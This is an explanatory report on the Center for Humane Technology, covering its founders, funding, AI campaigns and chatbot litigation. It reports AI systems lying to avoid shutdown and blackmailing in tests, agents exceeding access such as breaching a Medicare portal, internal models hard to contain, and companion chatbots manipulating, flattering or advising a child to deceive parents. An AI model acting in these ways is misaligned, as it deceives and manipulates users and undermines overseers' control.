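# Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and the Center for Humane Technology's AI campaigns

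## Who runs the Center for Humane Technology and how it came to AI

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that campaigns to change how companies design and release consumer technology. Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando, who had all worked in the technology industry, launched it in 2018. It focused mainly on social media for its first five years, and since 2023 it has focused mainly on artificial intelligence. The founders have kept most of their earlier approach, which was to explain a product's harms by looking first at how its maker earns money.

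### From a slide deck to a film

Harris grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area and did magic tricks as a child, which he says taught him how easily one person can steer what another perceives. He studied computer science at Stanford, where he took a class with B. J. Fogg, head of the university's Persuasive Technology Lab, before dropping out of his master's degree. In 2007 he founded the start-up Apture. Google bought it in 2011, and Harris went to work on its email app Inbox.

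In February 2013 Harris made a deck of 141 slides, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", and sent it to a few colleagues. He argued that Google, Apple and Facebook should "feel an enormous responsibility" for whether people spend their days buried in a phone. The colleagues passed it on, and tens of thousands of Google employees eventually looked at it. Harris later worked as a design ethicist at Google, and left in December 2015.

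Harris criticised the pursuit of engagement, the time and attention users give a product, which many companies measure and try to maximise. A company that sells advertising earns more the longer people look at the screen, so its designers have a reason to add whatever brings people back. Harris's favourite comparison is the slot machine. Someone who checks a phone sometimes finds a message and sometimes finds nothing, and the unpredictable reward makes checking a habit.

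Harris developed an alternative called Time Well Spent with James Williams, who had also worked at Google, and Joe Edelman, a former chief technology officer of CouchSurfing. They argued that designers should judge a product by how well it serves people's needs and values, and stop counting minutes of use as success. Harris presented the idea at a TEDx conference in Brussels in December 2014. The Center for Humane Technology's *Team and Board* still lists Williams and Edelman as co-founders of Time Well Spent.

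The phrase spread to the large technology companies. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent", and later that year Apple and Google released tools for tracking and limiting phone use. The Center for Humane Technology's staff biography *Tristan Harris* credits the movement with product changes at all three companies. That is fair, but a screen-time counter doesn't change a company's business model. CHT now puts much more emphasis on law than on persuading designers.

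Harris became famous outside the industry through *The Social Dilemma*, a docudrama directed by Jeff Orlowski that Netflix released in September 2020. It mixes interviews with former employees of technology companies, chiefly Harris, with an acted story about a family whose children become absorbed in their phones. Reviewers mostly liked it, though some found the acted scenes crude and thought the argument lacked nuance. It won two Emmy awards.

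Estimates of the film's audience vary. Netflix counted 38 million households in the first 28 days. The Center for Humane Technology estimates that the film has reached 100 million people, while Digital Content Next's *Tristan Harris*, a conference biography from 2026, gives a figure of over 150 million. Neither source explains its estimate, so the Netflix count, which covers a stated period, is the firmest of the three.

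### The other two founders

Aza Raskin is the son of Jef Raskin, who worked on Apple's Macintosh. He earned degrees in mathematics and physics at the University of Chicago, became an interface designer, headed user experience at Mozilla Labs and then led the design of Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. He also founded several companies. He is best known for inventing infinite scroll, the feature that loads more of a page as the reader nears the bottom, so there is never an end to stop at. According to the show notes for Utopias' *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?*, a September 2026 interview, he then watched bad incentives take over the feature, and he also testified in New Mexico's child-safety trial against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

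In 2017 Raskin founded the Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that uses AI to try to decode how animals communicate and depends on AI getting better. This is consistent with his role as one of the two public faces of a campaign about the dangers of AI, because CHT objects to the conditions under which companies build the technology. His work on the project also makes it harder to call the campaign anti-technology.

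Randima Fernando had been a product manager at the chip maker Nvidia and executive director of the nonprofit Mindful Schools. He was CHT's executive director for much of its early life. The tax return for the year to June 2025 no longer lists him among the officers and best-paid staff.

### The turn to AI

Harris had begun to broaden his focus before chatbots were in the news. At the 2022 South by Southwest festival, he spoke about what he and CHT call the "wisdom gap", in which technology creates new risks faster than institutions and culture learn to handle them. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT. It runs on a large language model, an AI system that is trained to predict text and can then converse, write and code.

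Harris and Raskin say that people who worked inside AI companies came to them in early 2023, worried that the companies were releasing systems too quickly because each was afraid of the others. The insiders wanted someone with a public voice to raise the alarm. This account rests on the founders' word, but it is easy to believe because several prominent AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, gave public warnings that spring. Insiders also had a clear reason to choose Harris and Raskin, who had already brought one complaint from inside Silicon Valley to a mass audience. In March 2023 the two gave a talk called *The AI Dilemma*, and AI has been CHT's main focus ever since.

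### Money

Donors gave far more in the year of that talk than in any earlier year. Contributions to CHT rose from $2.2 million in the year to June 2022 to $9.6 million in the year to June 2023. The talk came in the ninth month of the second year, and the public returns do not date individual gifts, so some of the money may have arrived earlier for other reasons. At least one donor cited AI when giving. The Porticus North America Foundation gave $300,000 in 2023 for "core mission support and the AI dilemma".

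The table below gives the Center's accounts from Form 990, the annual tax return that US nonprofits file. Figures up to 2024 are from *Center For Humane Technology*, in the database of these returns run by the newsroom ProPublica. The 2025 figures are from Siviq, a website that republishes the returns.

| Year to June | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
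|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 2019 | 2.93 | 1.93 | 1.33 |
| 2020 | 5.25 | 3.40 | 3.18 |
| 2021 | 3.50 | 3.03 | 3.65 |
| 2022 | 2.33 | 3.36 | 2.62 |
| 2023 | 9.46 | 3.32 | 8.76 |
| 2024 | 3.58 | 6.33 | 6.01 |
| 2025 | 5.79 | 5.81 | 5.99 |

In 2024, CHT had revenue of $3,581,637 and expenses of $6,329,475, and covered the gap with part of a $6.1 million surplus from the year before. In the year to June 2025 it came within $22,000 of breaking even, and it still held about a year's worth of spending in reserve. People often quote the 2024 figures alone, which suggests an organisation in trouble.

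The Center's funding sources are harder to establish. Grantable's *Center for Humane Technology*, a profile the fundraising-software company compiled from grantmakers' tax filings, lists $10.0 million in grants from 61 funders between 2020 and 2025. The largest funder is the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave about $1.9 million. The Lavin Family Foundation and the Foundation to Promote Open Society gave $1 million each, followed by the National Philanthropic Trust ($860,000), the Omidyar Network Fund ($800,000) and the Craig Newmark Foundation ($700,000).

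The Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust largely pass on money for donors who hold accounts with them, so their names don't show whose money it was. The list also accounts for well under half of the $23.6 million in contributions that CHT reported on its own returns for the five years to June 2025.

Some funders publish their grants and the reasons for them. The Ford Foundation gave CHT $500,000 between 2020 and 2022, before its turn to AI, for public advocacy, design standards, education and policy recommendations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, recommended a $500,000 grant in *Center for Humane Technology* (2023) for AI policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community" ("xrisk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival). The Packard Foundation's *Center for Humane Technology*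 lists a three-year, $600,000 grant made in 2025 from a programme on democracy, rights and governance. A quarter of it pays for a map of measures that might steer technology in a more humane direction.

CHT thus draws on two groups of donors who do not always get on, and its campaigns address the concerns of both. One group wants to protect children, democracy and public debate from technology companies now, and the other worries mainly about losing control of much more powerful AI later.

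### Who runs it now

Harris is president. Julie Guirado succeeded Daniel Barcay as executive director in February 2026. Center for Humane Technology's *Julie Guirado* confirms her title and says she leads the organisation's strategy across research, media and policy. Born in France, she trained at ESSEC business school, studied organisational psychology at Harvard, and managed finance and operations for companies and nonprofits before joining CHT as chief operating officer. Barcay, a former Google engineer and former vice president at the satellite company Planet, had been executive director since March 2024, according to The Org's *Daniel Barcay*.

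Raskin's formal position is more modest than his public role suggests. The return for the year to June 2025 lists him as a full-time "program advisor", and he is not on the board. The return names five board members, all unpaid and independent. Ben Rattray, the founder of the petition site Change.org, chairs the board, and Premal Shah, a co-founder of the lending charity Kiva, is treasurer. Another member, Peter Wang, is chief AI officer of the software company Anaconda. By January 2026, CHT also listed Harris and Barcay as board members.

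CHT is a small organisation for the attention it gets, and reported 22 employees in the year to June 2025. Barcay earned $290,016 in total that year, Raskin $260,924 and Harris $259,434.

### How it works

According to the same return, CHT spent $5.8 million, including $3.6 million on pay and benefits. Of the five contractors it paid more than $100,000, four did communications work, for a total of about $793,000. The fifth, the law firm Holland & Knight, received $329,483 for "legal & strategy". CHT also reported that it lobbies and that it had increased its work on AI education and policy.

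CHT's most visible work is in media. Harris and Raskin host a podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, which began in 2019 and had passed 10 million downloads by November 2021. They also appear in other people's films and on television. CHT runs a free online course for people who design technology, *Foundations of Humane Technology*, which drew 10,000 participants within months of its launch in 2022.

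CHT does much of its other work in private. Harris briefs heads of state, company chiefs and members of Congress, and a policy team drafts proposals for legislators. Harris has also testified publicly before Congress. In the mission statement it supplied for *Center for Humane Technology*, its page on the charity-rating site Charity Navigator, CHT asks that AI come under "proven safeguards". It names liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do; duties of care, which legally require reasonable steps against foreseeable harm; and protection for whistleblowers.

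Since 2024 CHT has also given technical advice to lawyers for families who blame a chatbot for a death or an injury, though it does not bring the cases itself. The chatbot is often a companion chatbot, meaning one presented or used as a friend, partner or character. Guirado's earlier job included connecting CHT's publicity with its policy and litigation work. These are linked in practice because a lawsuit gives journalists a story about a particular child and gives legislators a reason to hold a hearing.

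### The main AI campaigns, 2023 to 2026

- **March 2023:** Harris and Raskin give *The AI Dilemma*, the talk that opens the AI campaign.
- **March 2023:** Both sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking AI developers to pause the largest training runs for six months.
- **September 2024:** Harris warns about the pace of AI on Oprah Winfrey's television special for ABC.
- **October 2024:** Megan Garcia sues the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her son; CHT advises her lawyers.
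- **April 2025:** Harris gives a TED talk calling for a "narrow path" on which power comes with matching responsibility.
- **July 2025:** The Center for Humane Technology joins 20 other organisations in endorsing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Senate.
- **August 2025:** The parents of Adam Raine sue OpenAI over their son's death; CHT advises on the case.
- **March 2026:** CHT signs *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, alongside trade unions, religious groups and AI safety organisations.
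- **2026:** The documentary *The AI Doc* brings the founders' case on AI to a film audience.
- **2026:** CHT publishes *The AI Roadmap*, which sets out its proposals for policy.

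## The argument that a race makes AI dangerous, and how its claims have held up

Harris and Raskin gave *The AI Dilemma* on 9 March 2023 to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. The recording had 1.6 million views on YouTube by 11 May, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023). They opened with the chance of human extinction, but most of the talk is about how companies behave when each is afraid of the others.

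### Three rules and a request

Harris and Raskin base the argument on three "rules of technology". The first is that a new technology creates new responsibilities. In their example, nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras arrived. The second is that a technology starts a race if it gives people power. The third is that the race ends in tragedy if the racers don't coordinate, because no single player can stop it.

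The usual name for this is race dynamics, a situation in which each competitor takes less care for fear of losing to the others, though all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Competitors can behave this way without being malicious, so the founders could tell a room full of technologists that they had not come as adversaries.

Their main evidence was social media, which they called humanity's "first contact" with AI. The software that picks the next video on TikTok is a simple AI, and companies competing for attention used it on billions of people. Harris said that "humanity lost". By the time the harm was clear, elections, journalism and teenage friendship depended on the platforms, which made regulation very difficult. Language models were the second contact, and the founders wanted to act before society became as dependent on them. They expected the race for attention to become a "race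 to intimacy" between chatbots.

Their request was fairly modest. They wanted companies to slow the public release of large language models and show that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of drugs and aircraft must. "This is not about stopping the research," Harris said.

Two years later, in his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) kept the claim that a race makes AI dangerous but rebuilt the argument around it. He argued that spreading AI's power to everyone would probably lead to chaos, with more fraud, hacking and biological danger, while restricting it to a few companies or states would probably lead to dystopia. The narrow path between them matches power with responsibility at every level. He also made loss of control central to the argument. In 2023 he and Raskin had called it a real concern but set it aside. Harris said he used to doubt stories of scheming machines,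 but tests in which models lied to avoid shutdown had changed his mind.

The founders have probably reached their largest audience since then through *The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Roher, about to become a father, interviews the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as their critics. While promoting the film that October, Harris said the race changes once the competitors are more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to each other (Democracy Now!, *The AI Doc*, 2026).

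### Did humanity lose to social media?

The analogy depends on social media having done great damage, and researchers disagree about how much it did. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. The participants' well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a real but small gain.

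Such studies could understate the harm the founders describe. Harris complains that a teenager without an account "doesn't exist" socially, and an experiment in which one person quits while everyone else stays can't measure that. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, came closer by comparing American colleges that Facebook reached at different times. It found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, which is evidence of harm to a whole community, though again of modest size.

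The evidence of harm to democracy is weaker. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). People spent less time on the platforms, so the algorithms do hold attention, but their political polarisation did not measurably change. Three months may be too short to undo years of use. Still, Harris listed "breakdown of democracy" among the results of first contact, which goes well beyond anything these studies found.

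The argument has also reached the courts, where Raskin testified in New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta. The state accuses the company of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance. A court can rule on those accusations without deciding how much social media changed a generation's mental health.

So "humanity lost" is an overstatement, but the founders need the analogy mainly to show that competition can push companies towards designs few people would have chosen, and that late regulation is hard. Both points hold even if the average harm was small.

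### Half of AI researchers

Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance that humans would go extinct because they couldn't control AI. He asked whether people would board a plane if half its engineers thought it had the same chance of crashing.

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Each saw a random selection of questions, so only 162 answered the one Harris cited. They estimated how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median estimate was 10%. Harris mentioned only extinction, but the estimate also covered disempowerment that humanity could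 survive.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, called the claim false in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had counted only 81 people who put the chance at 10% or higher. That was a fair objection in April 2023, but AI Impacts then repeated the survey with a much bigger sample. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the results for both years.

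| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | 2022: people, mean, median | 2023: people, mean, median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149; 15.7%; 5% | 1,321; 16.2%; 5% |
| Human inability to control future AI | 162; 20.5%; 10% | 661; 19.4%; 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | 655; 14.4%; 5% |

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 51.4% of those who answered the question about control gave a probability of at least 10%. That is about 340 people, compared with Mitchell's 81, and the proportion stayed about the same. Another common doubt about the survey is that worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

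The founders picked the wording that produced the highest number. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet its median was twice as high. AI Impacts itself attributed this to noise or to a known bias that makes more detailed stories seem more probable. The founders could more safely have said that the typical AI researcher sees about a 5% chance of extinction or something comparable, which is still worrying.

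A different problem with the aeroplane comparison is that engineers have crash data, while AI researchers have no past extinctions to count. Expertise in machine learning may not help much in estimating the risk either, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Some people with that exposure give much higher figures. Klainerman (2026) collects several in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, including above 10% within a decade from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, and about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

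### Models that "taught themselves"

Raskin showed graphs in which models keep failing at arithmetic as they get bigger and then, "boom", succeed. He said nobody could predict when this would happen. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps often come from the way researchers score the answers, which can make steady improvement look sudden. For example, if a sum has a five-digit answer and is marked right only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 3% (0.5 to the fifth power). At 90% per digit, it scores 59%.

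This removes much of the mystery but does less to address the practical worry. Users need the whole answer to be correct, and a developer who watches only the pass rate will still be surprised.

The founders were right that GPT's theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, was improving, but their claim about how soon has held up poorly. They said that GPT had "almost the strategy level of a nine-year-old" by November 2022. The ages match an early paper by the psychologist Michal Kosinski. Tomer Ullman soon showed, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), that small changes such as making a container transparent led the model to give wrong answers. In Kosinski's own stricter version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the November 2022 model scored 20% and GPT-4 scored 75%, about the level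 of a six-year-old.

Harris said that models had "silently taught themselves" research-grade chemistry, but their training data included a great deal of chemistry. In The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, Mitchell argues that training data also explain AI's skill in languages it supposedly taught itself. The founders were more careful about languages than their critics acknowledge. Raskin told the audience that the model had been trained on many languages, and the Bengali example that Weiss-Blatt debunks came from Google.

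Harris's underlying point, that a general model can rival specialised ones at science nobody built it for, looks much stronger now. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins with some help from specialised models, and laboratory tests showed evidence of binding to all five targets. Raskin's other theme, that even experts underestimate the pace of AI progress, has held up best. His example was competition mathematics, where progress that forecasters expected to take four years took less than one. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude.

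### The last human election

Raskin predicted that 2024 would be "the last human election". He said people would still stand as candidates, but whoever had more computing power would win by using AI to write messages, test them on the whole population and build long relationships with voters.

That did not happen in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) reviewed 78 cases of AI-made political content from that year's elections. In half of them the makers did not intend to deceive, and in most of the rest they could have made something similar cheaply without AI.

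Experiments published in 2025 give the prediction more support. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. A bot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of television advertisements in earlier elections. A bot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar tests in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

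Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a far larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Its results are evidence against Raskin's mechanism. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while model size and personal tailoring mattered less. The more persuasive models also made more false statements. A campaign would therefore not need the most computing power, which is also worrying because small groups could compete. But the participants had agreed to a long political conversation with a machine, and much of a real campaign's work would be getting voters to do the same.

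### AI that strengthens AI

"Nukes don't make stronger nukes. But AI makes stronger AI." Raskin had thin evidence for this in March 2023. One model had generated some of its own training data and another had sped up pieces of code, but he admitted that nobody had yet fully applied the coding work to the model itself.

By 2026 the claim was true. Infobae reported from Anthropic's securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic also used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR found that the length of software tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about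 every 3.6 months.

Raskin now also says, in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, that whoever automates coding first "theoretically gets a runaway lead". Nobody has one yet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI puts the leading public models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly level on its benchmark index. Klainerman, a sceptic about AI doom, cautions that striking results don't by themselves demonstrate a "self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". He is right that faster progress and runaway progress are different. But the race argument depends only on faster progress, because a company that believes in a runaway lead will hurry whether or not one exists.

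### Hype, panic and the film

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) to describe critics who accept an industry's boasts about its power and turn them into warnings. Weiss-Blatt applied the term to the founders, and parts of the talk fit it well. Raskin described an imaginary "AlphaPersuade", which would practise against itself until it beat every human at persuasion. He called it "completely possible with today's technology", though shifts of a few points in an experiment fall far short of that.

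Vinsel's objection applies only where the companies' claims are unfounded, though, and their 2023 claims about what AI can do in mathematics or code now look restrained. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Bregman (2026) writes that he used to agree with the sceptics but changed sides because the alarmed experts kept being right. He has a point about capabilities, but correctly predicting how skilled AI will become does not show that it will end in catastrophe.

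The Center for Humane Technology answered five objections to the talk in May 2023. One objection was that the benefits outweigh the harms, and the Center replied that benefits count for little in a broken society. Another was that only wide release makes AI safe, and it replied that testing a system with real people is different from immediately building it into basic infrastructure. These are decent answers, but none of the five addresses the survey or the theory-of-mind ages, where the critics had their best evidence.

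Weiss-Blatt (2026) makes a similar charge against the film in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, saying it casts Harris as a moderate between "doomers" and enthusiasts while omitting CHT's grant from the Future of Life Institute. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* instead groups him with the critics of AI, opposite Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Harris's call to action closes the film, and its producers chose the subject after watching *The AI Dilemma*, so the film is not independent support for his case. Tallerico, in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, liked the film's refusal to settle the question, but several reviewers whom Weiss-Blatt quotes wanted Roher to push his interviewees harder.

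One of her examples is unfair. She quotes Harris saying in 2023 that he would have refused an AI cure for his mother's cancer, and presents this as opposition to using AI against the disease. But Harris was describing a cure that came with the extinction of the world a year later, which almost anyone would refuse.

Weiss-Blatt's criticism of the blackmail claim is stronger. Jeffrey Ladish, who works with CHT, says in the film that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail "on its own". Weiss-Blatt points out that the researchers had tried hundreds of prompts and put the model under heavy pressure. The same caution applies to the shutdown tests in Harris's TED talk. But by October 2026 the argument no longer depended on staged tests, because OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents in which its own agents misbehaved, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. One agent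 had breached an Australian Medicare data portal.

### Can competitors restrain themselves?

Harris's line about fear has a simple logic. Suppose a laboratory gains G by rushing while its rival waits, and rushing adds a probability p of a disaster that would do it harm C. The laboratory does better to rush if pC is smaller than G, and to wait if pC is larger, provided that it trusts its rival to wait too. Without that trust, it expects to face much of the danger anyway and lose the market as well, so it rushes. Fear therefore isn't enough, and each side also needs a way to check on the other. Harris allows for this when he says that "everyone knows that everyone knows" must come first.

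OpenAI paused some of its model training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed, including a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

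These pauses refute the crudest version of the race argument, in which no company can ever stop alone. They don't refute the more careful version, because OpenAI stopped only briefly, for a danger in its own building, and started again in under two weeks. A pause that let a rival overtake it would be a much harder test.

Company leaders have meanwhile come to agree with much of the founders' diagnosis. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing AI companies of gambling with human lives, the company's chief executive called for a collective effort to slow down, according to FOX News Radio's *Extra* (2026). On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only with proof of adequate safeguards.

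They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely next words, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can add ability without improving the score.

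That objection is serious because an agreement on the wrong number would just move the race elsewhere. It is also the kind of objection people raise when negotiating. Nearly four years after *The AI Dilemma*, two leading rivals were arguing in public about how to measure a limit, though neither had agreed to one.

### When the strongest models stay inside

The founders' original request has held up less well than their diagnosis. In 2023 they told companies that they could "still do your research as fast as possible" if they released less. This was hard to reconcile with their own claim that AI strengthens AI, because that happens inside the laboratory. They seem to have recognized the problem early, since within weeks both had signed the open letter asking for a pause in the largest training runs. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a page for the film's viewers, includes the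 principle that AI should have internationally agreed limits.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would give Harris and Raskin almost exactly what they asked for in 2023. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

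Slower release still helps with the harms the founders feared most in 2023, such as scams, manipulation and untested chatbots in children's apps, because those harms require a publicly available product. It does little about a model that escapes its test environment or speeds up the design of its successor. It may also leave the public less able to judge AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a split in which most people find AI modestly useful while many of its builders fear that it could destroy humanity. The stated purpose of the Center for Humane Technology's talk *The AI Dilemma* (2023) was to close that gap. Laboratories that kept their best models private would widen it, unless someone outside had the right to inspect them.

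## The campaign against chatbots designed for emotional attachment

In March 2023 Aza Raskin signed up to Snapchat posing as a 13-year-old girl and tested My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology that Snap had just added to the app. The imaginary girl was planning a trip with a 31-year-old man. My AI suggested ways to lie to her parents about it and, when she mentioned losing her virginity, suggested candles or music. Harris (2023) posted the results on 10 March, the day after the two founders gave *The AI Dilemma*, and added, "Our kids are not a test lab." Eleven days later Senator Bennet (2023) of Colorado cited the test in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Snap, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

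Snap responded in *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* that it had learned of many problems from people trying to trick the bot, and that only 0.01% of the bot's replies were "non-conforming", its label for text with violent references, sexually explicit terms, hate speech and the like. Advice about candles contains none of these, so the figure could easily have excluded the kind of answer Raskin got. Snap also made the bot consider the birth date on a user's account.

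Sternlicht (2023) reported the wider release on 19 April in *Snapchat is making its ChatGPT-powered A.I. bot available to all users*. When the children's media charity Common Sense Media reviewed the bot again in *My AI*, it could still "easily recreate" similar failures. Tests by a few adults looking for bad answers can show that the safeguards were weak, but not how often real children received such answers.

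### Why a company would want users to get attached

CHT worries at least as much about chatbots that work as intended as about those released before they were ready, like My AI. The founders use the phrase "race to intimacy" to describe how companies that used to compete for attention now compete to be the user's closest confidant. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend comes back more often, stays longer and reveals more. The company can sell that person a subscription and use the conversations to train its next model to be a better companion.

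CHT blames human-like design, meaning features that make a chatbot seem to be a person, such as first-person speech, stated feelings or a backstory. Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented or famous characters, had many such features. According to a lawsuit against the company, its characters stuttered to suggest nerves, wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", displayed the dots that mean someone is typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Garcia (2025), the mother who brought the suit, told a Senate hearing that the app's memory built a psychiatric profile of a child. At the same hearing, Torney (2025), of Common Sense Media, argued that unlimited praise exploits a teenager's need for validation.

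There is decent evidence that some companies do this and that it works. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. The bots answered roughly two in five with a guilt trip, a hint of what the user would miss or a similar tactic. When the researchers tried these replies on 3,300 American adults, the most effective produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps, a wellness product, used none of the tactics, so the technology does not make them inevitable.

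A company can also unintentionally build a chatbot that encourages emotional attachment. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, saying it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. People like flattery, so a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter.

The economic argument is weaker for companies that charge a flat fee, because each reply costs money to compute and a subscriber who chats all night may lose the company money. The incentive to keep users chatting is stronger for a start-up that needs user numbers to impress investors, or for a company that sells advertising, as OpenAI began to do in ChatGPT in early 2026.

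### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations became romantic or sexual. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024.

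Garcia sued Character AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in federal court in Florida that October. Google had rehired both founders two months earlier in a $2.7 billion deal. Garcia argued that the app was a defective product and that its makers had aimed it at children. It was the first wrongful-death suit against a chatbot company, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by Tech Justice Law, one of the two organisations representing her.

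CHT was an expert consultant to her lawyers. In its *Litigation Case Study*, it says it researched the app's design, taught the legal team how the technology worked and helped argue that competition had led to weak safeguards. It also counted more than 150 news reports about the case by June 2025. Because CHT was helping one side, its account of the case may be biased.

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the suit on First Amendment free speech grounds. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, explains that the company had plenty of precedent, because courts had repeatedly thrown out claims that media companies' speech led a young person to suicide or violence. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote, and that a win for Garcia would take that right away.

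Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead on 21 May 2025. A judge at this stage has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so she did not test them. The table sets out her order.

| Issue | What the judge decided | What she left open |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | The company may invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage" | Whether the output is speech |
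| Product liability | The app is a product where a claim concerns its design, such as missing age checks, and not the ideas expressed in it | Whether the design was defective |
| Negligence | Garcia had adequately alleged that the defendants owed a duty to reduce a foreseeable risk | Whether they breached it and so caused the death |
| Google | Garcia had adequately alleged that Google supplied a component and knowingly helped | Whether Google did either |
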